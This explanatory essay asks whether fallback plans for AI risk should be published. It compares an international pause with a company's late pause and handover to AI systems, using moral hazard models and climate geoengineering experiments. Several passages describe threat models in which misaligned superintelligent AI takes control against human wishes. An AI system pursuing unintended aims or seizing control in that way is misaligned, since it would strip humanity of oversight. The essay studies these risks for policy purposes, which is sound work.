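# Should fallback plans for AI risk be published? Moral hazard, signals and the value of open scrutiny

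## What is a fallback plan for AI risk, and why would anyone hesitate to publish it?

A fallback plan for AI risk is a plan that people prepare in case their preferred way of preventing an AI catastrophe, the main plan, fails or nobody adopts it. In late 2026, AI researchers and campaigners argued over one such pair of plans. The main plan was an international agreement to slow AI development, and the fallback was for a single leading company to use a lead of a few months over its rivals to do safety work. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) opposed a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) and defended considering both plans. He thinks the agreement offers a much better chance of survival and calls the fallback "a dangerous plan", but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that cannot get a global pause in time.

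Both plans are meant to reduce the danger from misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Alignment research is the work of preventing this. If misaligned systems became superintelligent, meaning smarter than humans in every way, they could gain control against human wishes, and people would be unable to take it back. This outcome is called AI takeover. Racing makes it more likely. A company or country races when it develops more capable AI faster than it thinks safe because it fears a rival will get there first. An international agreement would remove the reason to race. Under the company fallback, the race continues and a company tries to use a small head start well. Which plan is possible depends largely on political will, meaning the readiness of governments and companies to make sacrifices for safety.

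*AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, is a detailed version of the main plan. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the proposal on 9 July as the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

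Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the scenario's writers, drafted a detailed version of the fallback, a roadmap for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. Another writer condensed it in the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. The company keeps improving its AI systems until they can automate both AI research and ongoing safety research. It then pauses and has those systems work on safety for most of its remaining lead. It pauses this late because more capable systems get more safety research done per week. Before a competitor overtakes it, the company hands the management of further development to AI systems that it has, with luck, made trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover".

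Even a lead of a few months may be optimistic. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is on course to have less than one month of usable lead time. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's writers, doubts that even a few months would be enough. He said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that aligning a mind smarter than its makers would probably take more than a year.

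The case for a fallback rests on how likely the main plan is to fail. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give their own proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. By that estimate, there is at least an 80% chance that it won't happen, and it then matters whether anyone has prepared an alternative. Some of Alexander's critics accept this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects most of Alexander's essay but agrees that a global pause is the best course, that it probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from the fallback.

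### Two ladders of plans

Discussion of fallback plans relies on lettered lists, and the letters do not always mean the same thing. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published the earlier list in October 2025, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. It has five levels, although the title names four. Each level assumes less political will than the one above it and so leaves less room for safety work.

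| Plan | Political will | What it buys for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years of heavy investment, with AI capabilities growing slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years of focused effort |
| C | The leading AI company will spend its own lead | 2–9 months, then a quick and possibly "janky" handover to AI systems |
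| D | Minimal support from institutions | The efforts of a small team inside the company, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost none | Almost nothing, so the task becomes raising political will |

According to a machine-written abstract of the post, Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's estimates, and there are no past cases to test them against. If they are roughly right, moving from Plan E to Plan A would remove about nine tenths of the risk. Kokotajlo's estimate for the AI 2040 deal, roughly 15%, is higher than Greenblatt's for Plan A, but it covers total catastrophe of any kind and applies to a more specific agreement.

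Greenblatt weighed how likely each situation was as well as how dangerous, and advised putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. A person can therefore believe that Plan A is far safer and still publicly recommend that most of the work go into other plans.

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 list sets out choices an American president might face in 2028 or 2029. Under Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", the companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the government adds guardrails, but only as many as it can while still beating China, which means a delay of a few months at most. Plan B adds attempts to hold back Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage. Plan S is "shut it all down", and Plan A is the verified deal with China.

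The two lists agree most closely at the top. Greenblatt's Plan B requires the US government to obtain one to three years, while the AI Futures Project defines its Plan B by conflict with China. Greenblatt's Plan C is for a company to carry out when governments will not act. Kokotajlo describes Plan C as national policy, although its roadmap is mainly about a company. In Greenblatt's Plan D, a small team is still trying to reduce the risk, whereas Plan D in the AI Futures Project's later list is simply the race. The later list also drops Plan E and adds a Plan S. Plan S is not obviously a fallback, since it too depends on a deal with China and its supporters would call it their main plan.

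Alexander then simplified the second list into two categories. His "Plan A" covers Plan S and other kinds of global pause, and his "Plan C" covers Plans B and C and part of D. So someone criticizing "Plan C" in the arguments of late 2026 may mean a voluntary pause by one careful company, or a much wider set of policies that includes sabotage.

Plans B, C and D are not inherently fallbacks. Kokotajlo said that a government could lead with any of them, or could negotiate first and keep it as "the backup if the negotiations fail". A plan is a fallback only if another comes before it. The actions might look much alike in both cases, so a company that is building AI as fast as it can may find it hard to convince anyone that it would have preferred a treaty.

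### Having, publishing and recommending

Much of the disagreement about fallbacks runs together three acts: having a fallback, publishing it and recommending it.

A government or company has a fallback once its people have worked out what they would do if the main plan failed, even if they tell no one else. Even a secret fallback can do harm, because the officials who know about it may push less hard for the main plan. A movement can also have a fallback without every member working on it. Mowshowitz accepts that the world as a whole should pursue the pause and prepare for its failure, but he doubts that each person or group should divide its effort the same way.

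Publishing a fallback plan lets outsiders respond to it. A legislature might ease off because of the plan, a rival might exploit it, and an outside researcher might point out that it will not work. Outsiders cannot respond to a plan they have never heard of, but they can guess at one and respond to that. CA23, for instance, infers from Anthropic's conduct a "revealed strategy" of racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pausing to do alignment research. Such guesses may be kinder or harsher than the real plan. A group deciding whether to publish therefore has to compare its own account of the fallback with the account that others will otherwise give.

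Recommending a fallback goes further, because it means urging someone to carry it out. The AI Futures Project published five plans and recommends one. Its writers agree that choosing the lesser evil is generally correct, but they decline to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of ending in human extinction or global dictatorship, and wanted to advocate "something that is actually good". Even so, the project launched Plan A with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of".

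Describing and recommending are harder to separate in the project's supplements. Greenblatt and Larsen call their Plan C roadmap a recommendation for what to do with limited resources, not a prediction, since they expect companies to do something much less reasonable. Their advice applies only if a company finds itself in this position with this little support, which is consistent with thinking the position itself a disaster. But other people can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the advice, and a company that wants to keep building has a reason to leave it out. Alexander recommends the fallback in a different way, by asking campaigners not to destroy the conditions it would need, such as leading companies that take alignment seriously and employ good people to work on it. He does not ask anyone to give up on a pause.

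### Reasons for and against publication

Planning fallbacks of this kind was once normal in the field. According to Alexander, people worried about AI risk assumed until about 2023 that a global pause was unlikely and that they should prepare for a world without one. Then ChatGPT made the general public aware of the subject, a pause began to look more achievable, and effort shifted towards it. He complains that newcomers now either have never heard of the fallback or take it for "some kind of accelerationist plot". This suspicion is one of the things a group has to consider when it publishes a fallback plan.

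People who hesitate to publish a fallback plan have four worries. People may put less effort into the main plan once they know a fallback exists. Governments may take the fallback as a signal that even the people who proposed the main plan no longer expect it to succeed. Companies may use it as an excuse to race, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He writes that Alexander's careful plan and open jingoism "amount to basically the exact same thing". And rivals may learn from it how large a lead a company thinks it has, or at what point it intends to pause.

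The main benefits of publication are criticism and readiness. Outsiders can find faults in a plan only if they can read it. The AI Futures Project holds that most AI policy proposals turn out not to work when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed, and it published its own story knowing that people would attack it. A published plan also gives readers something to compare other proposals with. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander recalls that Kokotajlo hoped Plan A would serve as a "floor", so that a voter who heard a politician propose a ban on data centres could ask what the ban would lead to and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

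Readiness matters because the people in companies and government who would have to carry out a fallback may have only months to do it. Kokotajlo expects any success to come from muddling along in a "janky" way, whatever anyone has written down, but he told 80,000 Hours that the odds still depend heavily on how far people have thought through the possibilities beforehand.

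## When does a fallback reduce effort on the main plan?

The first worry about publishing a fallback is that people who know about it will put less effort into the main plan. Economists have studied this kind of effect since the 1960s as moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone or something else will bear part of the loss. In their models, a fallback usually reduces effort. Whether the reduction does harm depends on who bears the loss and how well people understand the fallback.

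### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Nineteenth-century insurers used the term "moral hazard" for insured people's tendency to be less careful about fire and other risks. The economist Kenneth Arrow took up the idea in a 1963 article on medical care. He thought the case for insurance was overwhelming and wanted governments to supply it where markets did not, but he accepted that it weakens incentives. In 1968 Mark Pauly replied that full insurance may not be best, because insured people use more medical care and spread the cost over everyone else who buys the policy. According to Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from a health economics institute, Pauly called this a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", and Arrow conceded the point.

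The term therefore does not imply wrongdoing. A campaigner who spends fewer hours on a treaty after reading about a good fallback may be making a sensible choice. The economists Arnott and Stiglitz point out that weaker incentives to avoid accidents do not alone prove that a market is inefficient. Proving inefficiency requires finding an intervention that would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

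Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to insurers' inability to observe how much care their customers take. If an insurer could see how carefully each customer drove, it could penalise carelessness, and full coverage would do no harm. Because it usually can't, the best available contract leaves part of the loss with the customer. This is why accident policies have a deductible, the part of each claim that customers pay. Holmstrom also showed that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. Effort on an AI treaty is hard to observe too, since outsiders can rarely tell whether an official negotiated as hard as possible.

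*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two ways moral hazard can arise without an insurance policy. A company may have too few assets to pay for the damage it might cause, or it may expect the government to bail it out. Either way, someone else bears the losses above a certain level, so the company has less reason to prevent them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, applies this analysis to the developers of the most advanced AI systems.

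Risk compensation occurs when people take less care because a protective measure makes them feel safer, even if they would bear the whole loss themselves. The usual example is a driver who puts on a seat belt and then drives faster. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that US safety rules had reduced what drivers stood to lose in an accident, and that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he said the rules had led to more accidents but that each tended to do less harm, so the number of drivers killed did not change. He also called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said economists still debate the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the protection from the safety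 devices appeared to far outweigh it.

The two effects often occur together. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt accepts more risk and also imposes more on pedestrians, who have no belt. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) describes Peltzman as concluding that extra deaths outside the cars offset the lives that regulation saved inside them.

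AI risk involves the same mixture. Researchers who relax because of a fallback would be among the victims of an AI takeover, so their behaviour is partly risk compensation. But company leaders who weigh only their own lives and fortunes ignore the harm to almost everyone else. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calls this problem the "hazard externality", meaning that each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

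### A model of effort

Economists distinguish self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it less severe (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, *Prevention and Precaution*, 2025). Work on the main plan is a kind of self-protection, and a fallback is a kind of self-insurance. A small model can show how they interact.

Suppose an actor, such as a government, chooses how much effort *e* to put into the main plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plan succeeds with probability *e*. Effort costs *ke*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the one before, and *k* sets how expensive effort is overall. If the main plan fails, the actor loses *L*. A fallback removes a share *r* of that loss. One can also think of *r* as the chance that the fallback prevents a catastrophe after the main plan has failed. The actor tries to minimise the expected loss plus the cost of effort:

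(1 − *e*) × *L*(1 − *r*) + *ke*²/2

A little more effort reduces the expected loss at the rate *L*(1 − *r*) and raises the cost at the rate *ke*. The actor stops when these are equal, so the chosen effort is

*e*\* = *L*(1 − *r*)/*k*

provided that this is no more than 1. A better fallback means a larger *r* and less effort, because failure is no longer so much worse than success. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave the same reason in 1972, in a passage that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, for expecting people with insurance to protect themselves less when insurers cannot observe what they do.

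The table gives some results for *k* = 200. The units are arbitrary.

| Loss if the main plan fails | Fallback | Effort | Expected loss | Expected loss plus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 0.30 | 42 | 51 |
| 60 | Removes half the loss | 0.15 | 25.5 | 27.75 |
| 180 | None | 0.90 | 18 | 99 |
| 180 | Removes half the loss | 0.45 | 49.5 | 69.75 |
| 180 | Removes a tenth, but the actor believes half | 0.45 | 89.1 | 109.35 |
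| 180 | Removes a tenth, and the actor knows it | 0.81 | 30.8 | 96.4 |

In the first two pairs of rows, the fallback halves effort. When the potential loss is 60, the expected loss still drops from 42 to 25.5. The main plan was likely to fail anyway, so the smaller loss from failure outweighs its somewhat higher probability. When the potential loss is 180, the actor had been working hard enough to give the main plan a 90% chance of success. Halving that effort raises the expected loss from 18 to 49.5.

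From the formula for effort, *L*(1 − *r*) equals *ke*\* at the effort the actor chooses, so the expected loss is *ke*\*(1 − *e*\*). This is greatest when effort is one half and falls equally on either side. If effort without a fallback is *e*₀, adding a fallback raises the expected loss exactly when the new effort lies between 1 − *e*₀ and *e*₀. A fallback therefore always reduces the expected loss if *e*₀ is one half or less. To reduce the expected loss when *e*₀ is higher, the fallback has to remove more than a third of the loss if *e*₀ is 0.6, and more than eight ninths if *e*₀ is 0.9.

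The AI Futures Project gives its main plan a 5–20% chance of success. At those odds, having a fallback is better in the model, even if it halves the effort that people put into the main plan. But the model assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. A treaty may instead need political will to reach some minimum level, in which case a small drop in effort could remove most of its chance of success.

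### Who bears the loss

The total cost in the last column of the table includes the actor's effort. When the potential loss is 180, a fallback that removes half of it raises the actor's expected loss but reduces the total cost from 99 to about 70. An actor who bears the whole loss and understands the fallback is never worse off for having it. The actor could have kept effort at 0.90, for a total cost of 90, and reduced it only because that lowered the total further.

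The harm to society comes from losses that fall on other people. Suppose outsiders stand to lose another 180 if the main plan fails, and the fallback would halve their loss too. Their expected loss, like the actor's, rises from 18 to 49.5, but they save nothing on effort. The increase of 31.5 slightly exceeds the actor's gain of 29.25, so the fallback leaves the actor and the outsiders worse off overall. In an AI catastrophe, the outsiders would be nearly all of humanity, and their potential loss would be many times larger than the actor's.

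An actor may do too little for other people even without a fallback. In Holmstrom's later theory of teams, members do all of their own work but receive only a share of the benefit, so an action can be worthwhile for the team but not for the person who has to take it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether AI models follow these incentives. Each model could keep a reward, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger to another player. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share of the team's benefit was just too small to make up for the fee and the lost reward, and always paid when the share was just large enough. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

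An incentive to do less does not guarantee that anyone will do less, and experiments need to test whether people behave as the model predicts. People who work on AI risk because they care about everyone's survival already consider losses that a self-interested actor would ignore. For them, unlike for a company, a good fallback may be a sound reason to move some effort elsewhere.

### What people believe about the fallback

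An actor chooses effort based on how good they think the fallback is, so they can cut effort too far if they overrate it. Suppose they believe that the fallback will remove half of a loss of 180, when it will remove only a tenth. Effort falls to 0.45 and the expected loss rises to 89, almost five times what it was with no fallback. The total cost rises from 99 to about 109, so even an actor who bears the entire loss is worse off. At the lower potential loss of 60, the same mistake raises the expected loss from 42 to about 46, whereas a fallback that really removed half the loss would have reduced it.

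Honest publication can correct this mistake. If the actor learns that the fallback removes only a tenth of the loss, effort returns to 0.81 and the expected loss falls from 89 to about 31. Greenblatt and Larsen's bleak forecast for their own roadmap provides this kind of information. A reader who had assumed a responsible company could handle the problem alone has more reason to support an international agreement after reading it.

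There is also an argument for secrecy. If someone prepares a fallback that removes half the loss and the actor never hears of it, effort stays at 0.90 and the expected loss is 9, lower than any figure in the table. But this works only if the people working on the main plan believe they have no fallback, and keep believing it while others prepare one. In practice many people already have some idea of what would happen if negotiations failed. They may expect companies to become more careful, or the government to step in at the last moment. Publishing a fallback reduces effort if it is better than what people had assumed, and increases effort if it is worse.

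### When the main plan needs other people to join

So far the actor has controlled the main plan alone. An international slowdown works only if others take part, so a fallback can also do harm by making governments less willing to join. Suppose a government gets 10 from a slowdown that others join and 0 if it slows down alone. It can instead choose a safe alternative worth 4, whatever the others do. If *p* is the chance that the others join, joining is worth 10*p* on average, so it makes sense when *p* is above 40%. If the alternative improves to 6, joining makes sense only when *p* is above 60%.

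Every government still prefers a successful slowdown to the alternative, but the slowdown has become harder to achieve. Suppose joining is worth 10 to each government if the others join and 0 if they don't. If each government thinks there is an even chance that the others will join, joining is worth 5 on average. If the alternative is worth 4, they all join and get 10 each. If the alternative improves to 6, they all stay out and get 6 each. The improvement leaves each government 4 worse off, even though none of them misjudged the alternative's value and no loss fell on outsiders.

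Publication matters here because each government must guess what the others will do. A government that improves its alternative in secret changes only its own threshold. If it publishes the improvement, the others learn that it now needs more confidence before it will join, so they have reason to lower their own estimates of *p*. Assigning zero to slowing down alone is a simplification, but in Gan's model of competing AI companies, one company's restraint also achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

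A fallback discourages an attempt at the main plan if people can use it only by not making the attempt, but it makes the attempt less risky if they can still use it after failing. The alternative in this example is open only to a government that stays out of the slowdown. Suppose instead that a government that joined and found itself alone could still get 3 from the fallback. Joining would then make sense when *p* was above about 43%, even with an alternative worth 6. If the government could still get the full 6, it would lose nothing by trying.

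The company fallback partly discourages effort on the main plan, because a company that pauses alone in the hope that others will follow uses up the lead its fallback depends on. A government's plan to restrict chip exports if talks collapse would probably remain more usable, since negotiating need not use up the means of carrying it out.

### When a fallback increases effort

A frightening fallback can make people work harder on the main plan. In the model, this happens if reading about the fallback raises their estimate of *L*, the loss from failure, by enough to outweigh the share of the loss that the fallback removes. If the fallback removes a tenth of the loss, effort rises when their estimate goes up by more than about 11%. If it removes half, their estimate has to more than double. A weak and alarming fallback is therefore more likely to increase effort than a good one. Seat belts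 may have a similar effect. According to a second-hand account in Angry Bear's blog post *Peltzman Effect*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav suggested that putting on a seat belt might remind drivers of the danger and make them more careful. However, fear could also lead people to give up.

Effort can also increase if the two plans share components, because work on the fallback then makes the main plan easier. In the model, this means a smaller *k*. With a potential loss of 60 and a fallback that removes half of it, effort was 0.15. If the shared work also cuts *k* from 200 to 80, effort rises to 0.375, higher than with no fallback, and the expected loss falls to 18.75.

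Safety research is the clearest example of a shared component. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes this research as producing methods to align models, see inside them and test them. A company with a few months' lead would need these methods, and so would governments that had agreed to develop AI slowly. A plan to sabotage foreign data centres has much less in common with a treaty and might make one harder to negotiate.

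A fallback can also come with conditions. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, recalls Ehrlich and Becker's surprising result that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people with more of one want less of the other, but insurance and self-protection could be complements. An insurer who can see a customer's precautions may lower the premium in return, which gives the customer a reason to take more precautions. A government could similarly offer emergency help only to companies that had supported a slowdown and accepted inspections. It would have to be willing to refuse other companies during an emergency, and companies might doubt that it would.

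Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest a similar condition for software. They consider AI agents that can automatically undo their mistakes, for example by cancelling a pending payment. If undoing mistakes becomes easy, developers may be tempted to let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They would keep the recovery system but record each use of it as a permanent mark against the agent that caused the failure. This works like an insurance deductible, because a mistake still carries a penalty after the system has repaired it. The remedy also needs many small failures that people can record and learn from, which a fallback for an AI takeover would not provide.

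### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

A fallback could also do harm without reducing anyone's effort. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures may delay failure until AI systems are powerful enough to do much more damage. They present this as a puzzle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. Without it she will break a few bones, and with it she may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The version for AI has four premises:

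- A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
- The expected power of AI at the first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
- If one expects an action to make things worse, one should not do it.

The argument does not cover every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time. But the argument might cover a fallback that keeps development going, such as the company fallback with its late pause. If this plan reassured a government that would otherwise have stopped development earlier, it would have the same effect as the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention a similar effect, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so becomes dangerous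 sooner.

The third premise is much weaker if nobody has stopped the race. Rivals would then keep building AI, so withholding the company fallback would not keep AI at a less dangerous level. The argument is therefore stronger against using a fallback to reassure a government that could still stop development than against preparing one for a government that has already refused to do so.

The third premise also fails for a pause that holds AI at its current level while safety research continues. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a model in use from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the danger from training while it lasts, but the danger from existing models remains. The paper also assumes that more capable models are more dangerous, which supports the second premise. It notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces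 the danger, so we have no good estimate of how long a particular measure would postpone failure or whether it would prevent it.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions, that causing damage is much easier than achieving near-perfect safety, and that even a brief period in which danger gets ahead could be disastrous. Simple arithmetic partly supports them, since denying that failure is certain is not enough to defeat the argument. If the climber is sure to have a minor fall without chalk, and a fall from higher up would be ten times as bad, giving her chalk is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of never falling above 90%.

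The calculation changes if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be. Once the climber is so high that a fall would kill her, climbing further adds no danger, and delaying the fall gives her more time alive. Cappelen and colleagues accept that with such a limit their argument would apply only up to a height that might be fatal. They doubt that the harm from AI has a limit, since a system might do something worse than kill everyone. But for people who expect the first serious failure to be a takeover, postponing it would have little downside and could give humanity more years.

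Holists reply that we should judge the total harm rather than the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can escape. Saving the village makes the first attack much larger, but it clearly saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI disasters are less predictable. A small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and preventing the small one might make the final disaster come sooner. They concede that the overall effect is complicated. Other holists hope to learn from a larger failure, or expect the benefits of AI to outweigh the eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the climbing argument applies again to each later climb, and that the benefits are very uncertain.

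The third reply, mitigation, is the most relevant to fallback plans. Mitigators accept that the climber will fall, so they put a net or cushions below her. Cappelen and colleagues think this would do little against a final AI catastrophe, because undoing damage is harder than causing it and some damage is permanent. They add that mitigation may delay failures or make their timing more variable. If damage grows steeply with time, the extra damage from later failures is greater than the damage avoided when failures come earlier.

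Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for measures that both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climb safer, and the climber could grab them to slow her fall. The researchers agree that climbing with handles could be a great idea, even though she might fall from higher up. A fallback would be like the handles if it made AI systems less likely to escape control and helped people limit the damage if one did. To judge whether a fallback does this, people need to know how long it lets development continue and what its authors would do after a failure.

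## What happened in other fields when a fallback was made public?

Climate researchers have argued for decades about whether to discuss fallbacks in public, and they have run experiments to test whether this does harm. Their main plan is to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and they have three fallbacks. Adaptation means preparing for a warmer climate, for example by building sea walls. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. Critics have argued that all three weaken the effort to cut emissions.

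### How the climate fallbacks became public

Adaptation to climate change was the first to face this objection. In 2007 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, that climate policy had neglected adaptation because people saw it as a distraction from cutting emissions. The neglect left people less protected against warming that was already unavoidable. Adaptation is now an accepted part of climate strategy, according to *Navigating Plan C*, SRM360's introduction to the solar geoengineering debate. Nobody knows whether emissions would have fallen faster if the taboo had lasted.

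The form of solar geoengineering that researchers discuss most would use aircraft to spray sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere, cooling the planet much as a large volcanic eruption does. This would be fast and fairly cheap. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic, and the warming could return quickly if the spraying stopped. Few scientists wrote about the idea until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an essay arguing that it deserved research because governments were failing to cut emissions. In a companion article, Mark Lawrence described scientists' dilemma as "to speak or not to speak".

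*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009), a report by a group of scientists, lists the reasons their colleagues had stayed silent about geoengineering. One was the fear that it would "undercut human resolve to deal with the cause of the original problem". The group took this fear seriously but thought the issue was too complicated for anyone to say whether research would discourage emissions cuts.

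The dispute continues. In 2022 one group of scholars called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and in 2023 another group replied by calling for balanced research, according to Heyen and Tavoni (2024) in *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, committed about £57 million to study ways to cool the planet, including through small outdoor experiments. Private funding is also growing, according to Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025) in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) still warns of "a new form of moral hazard in climate action". Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, raises the same objection to all three fallbacks.

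The objection has already delayed research. In 2021, Harvard scientists postponed an experiment in Sweden after pressure from Indigenous and environmental groups. They had planned to release a tiny amount of reflective particles, which nobody thought would harm the environment. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, say the opponents feared that even safe research would distract politicians from emissions cuts and lead step by step to use of the technology.

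### Do people lose interest in cutting emissions?

Most studies have found that learning about solar geoengineering doesn't reduce people's support for emissions cuts. According to SRM360's summary of the research on public attitudes, support generally stays the same and sometimes increases. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a short text about geoengineering and others a different text or none, then compare the groups' support for climate policy.

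Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, surveyed 2,509 US residents. They randomly assigned them to read about solar geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither. Everyone then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax and an international treaty. None of the texts changed average support by a statistically significant amount. People who read both texts scored 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) higher than people who read neither, a very small difference that may be due to chance.

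People who read the geoengineering text became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts, by 0.144 standard deviations. They became more likely to think that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies, by 0.195 standard deviations. Reading about the fallback made the main plan, cutting emissions, seem more necessary to them, though their support for particular policies hardly changed.

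Surveys like this record only what people say. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, also measured what people did. Their 2,284 American participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about three short texts. Depending on the participant, one text was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants could then give their earnings to charity and click on links to real petitions. The study also covered subjects such as abortion and gene editing, so participants could not easily guess that the researchers were interested in climate change.

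About 15% of each group donated to a climate charity, and about 16% clicked on the climate petition. Average support for a carbon tax, on a five-point scale, was 3.71 among people who had read about geoengineering and 3.80 or 3.81 in the other groups. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also tested how large an effect they could rule out, and concluded that reading about geoengineering changed the chance of donating by less than 5 percentage points. Five points is a third of the 15% who donated, so the test rules out a large drop in donations but not a modest one.

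*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2015) reports an experiment in which 658 people in Germany received €10 each. They could keep the money or spend it on carbon offsets, each of which cost €1 and paid for a 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide emissions. People who had read only about climate change bought an average of 4.00 offsets, and people who had also read about geoengineering bought 4.59. The difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to about 0.8 offsets and became significant after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes and backgrounds.

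That adjustment is a weakness because participants answered some of the attitude questions after reading the texts, which may have affected their answers. Antoan and colleagues warn that adjusting for such answers can bias a result. The German study is therefore better evidence that reading about geoengineering did not reduce offset purchases than that it increased them. Even people who thought geoengineering would work bought no fewer offsets, although the effort model in the previous section predicts that they would be the first to cut back. Of the people who had read about geoengineering, 42% said the information made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% said it made them less alarmed.

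Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, found that Americans who had learned about geoengineering were significantly more likely to say they would vote for a national carbon tax. Antoan and colleagues have the same concern about adjustment in this study. They add that the increase came from people with egalitarian and communitarian views, many of whom were probably liberals, whereas in their own survey learning about geoengineering appeared to increase support slightly among people who were *not* liberals.

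### A drop in newsletter sign-ups

The largest study also contains the strongest evidence of harm. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner (2024) ran three experiments using Facebook advertisements for a large US environmental group, which reached about 340,000 users in total. The first asked people to "like" the group's page. Describing solar geoengineering as part of "rational" or "sensible" climate policy made no significant difference to the number who did.

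In the second experiment, they invited about 91,000 users interested in the environment to sign up for the group's newsletter. One advertisement was only about cutting emissions. Others presented solar geoengineering or carbon removal as a "complement" to emissions cuts or as a "substitute" for them. The table gives the share of users who signed up.

| Advertisement | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
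|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Solar geoengineering as a complement | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering as a substitute | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |
| Carbon removal as a complement | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal as a substitute | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

Among liberals, every mention of a fallback reduced sign-ups by more than a third. Presenting solar geoengineering as a complement reduced them by more than half, even though that advertisement told readers not to let the technology distract them and asked them to help cut emissions. Merk and Wagner accept that the fallbacks crowded out engagement in this experiment.

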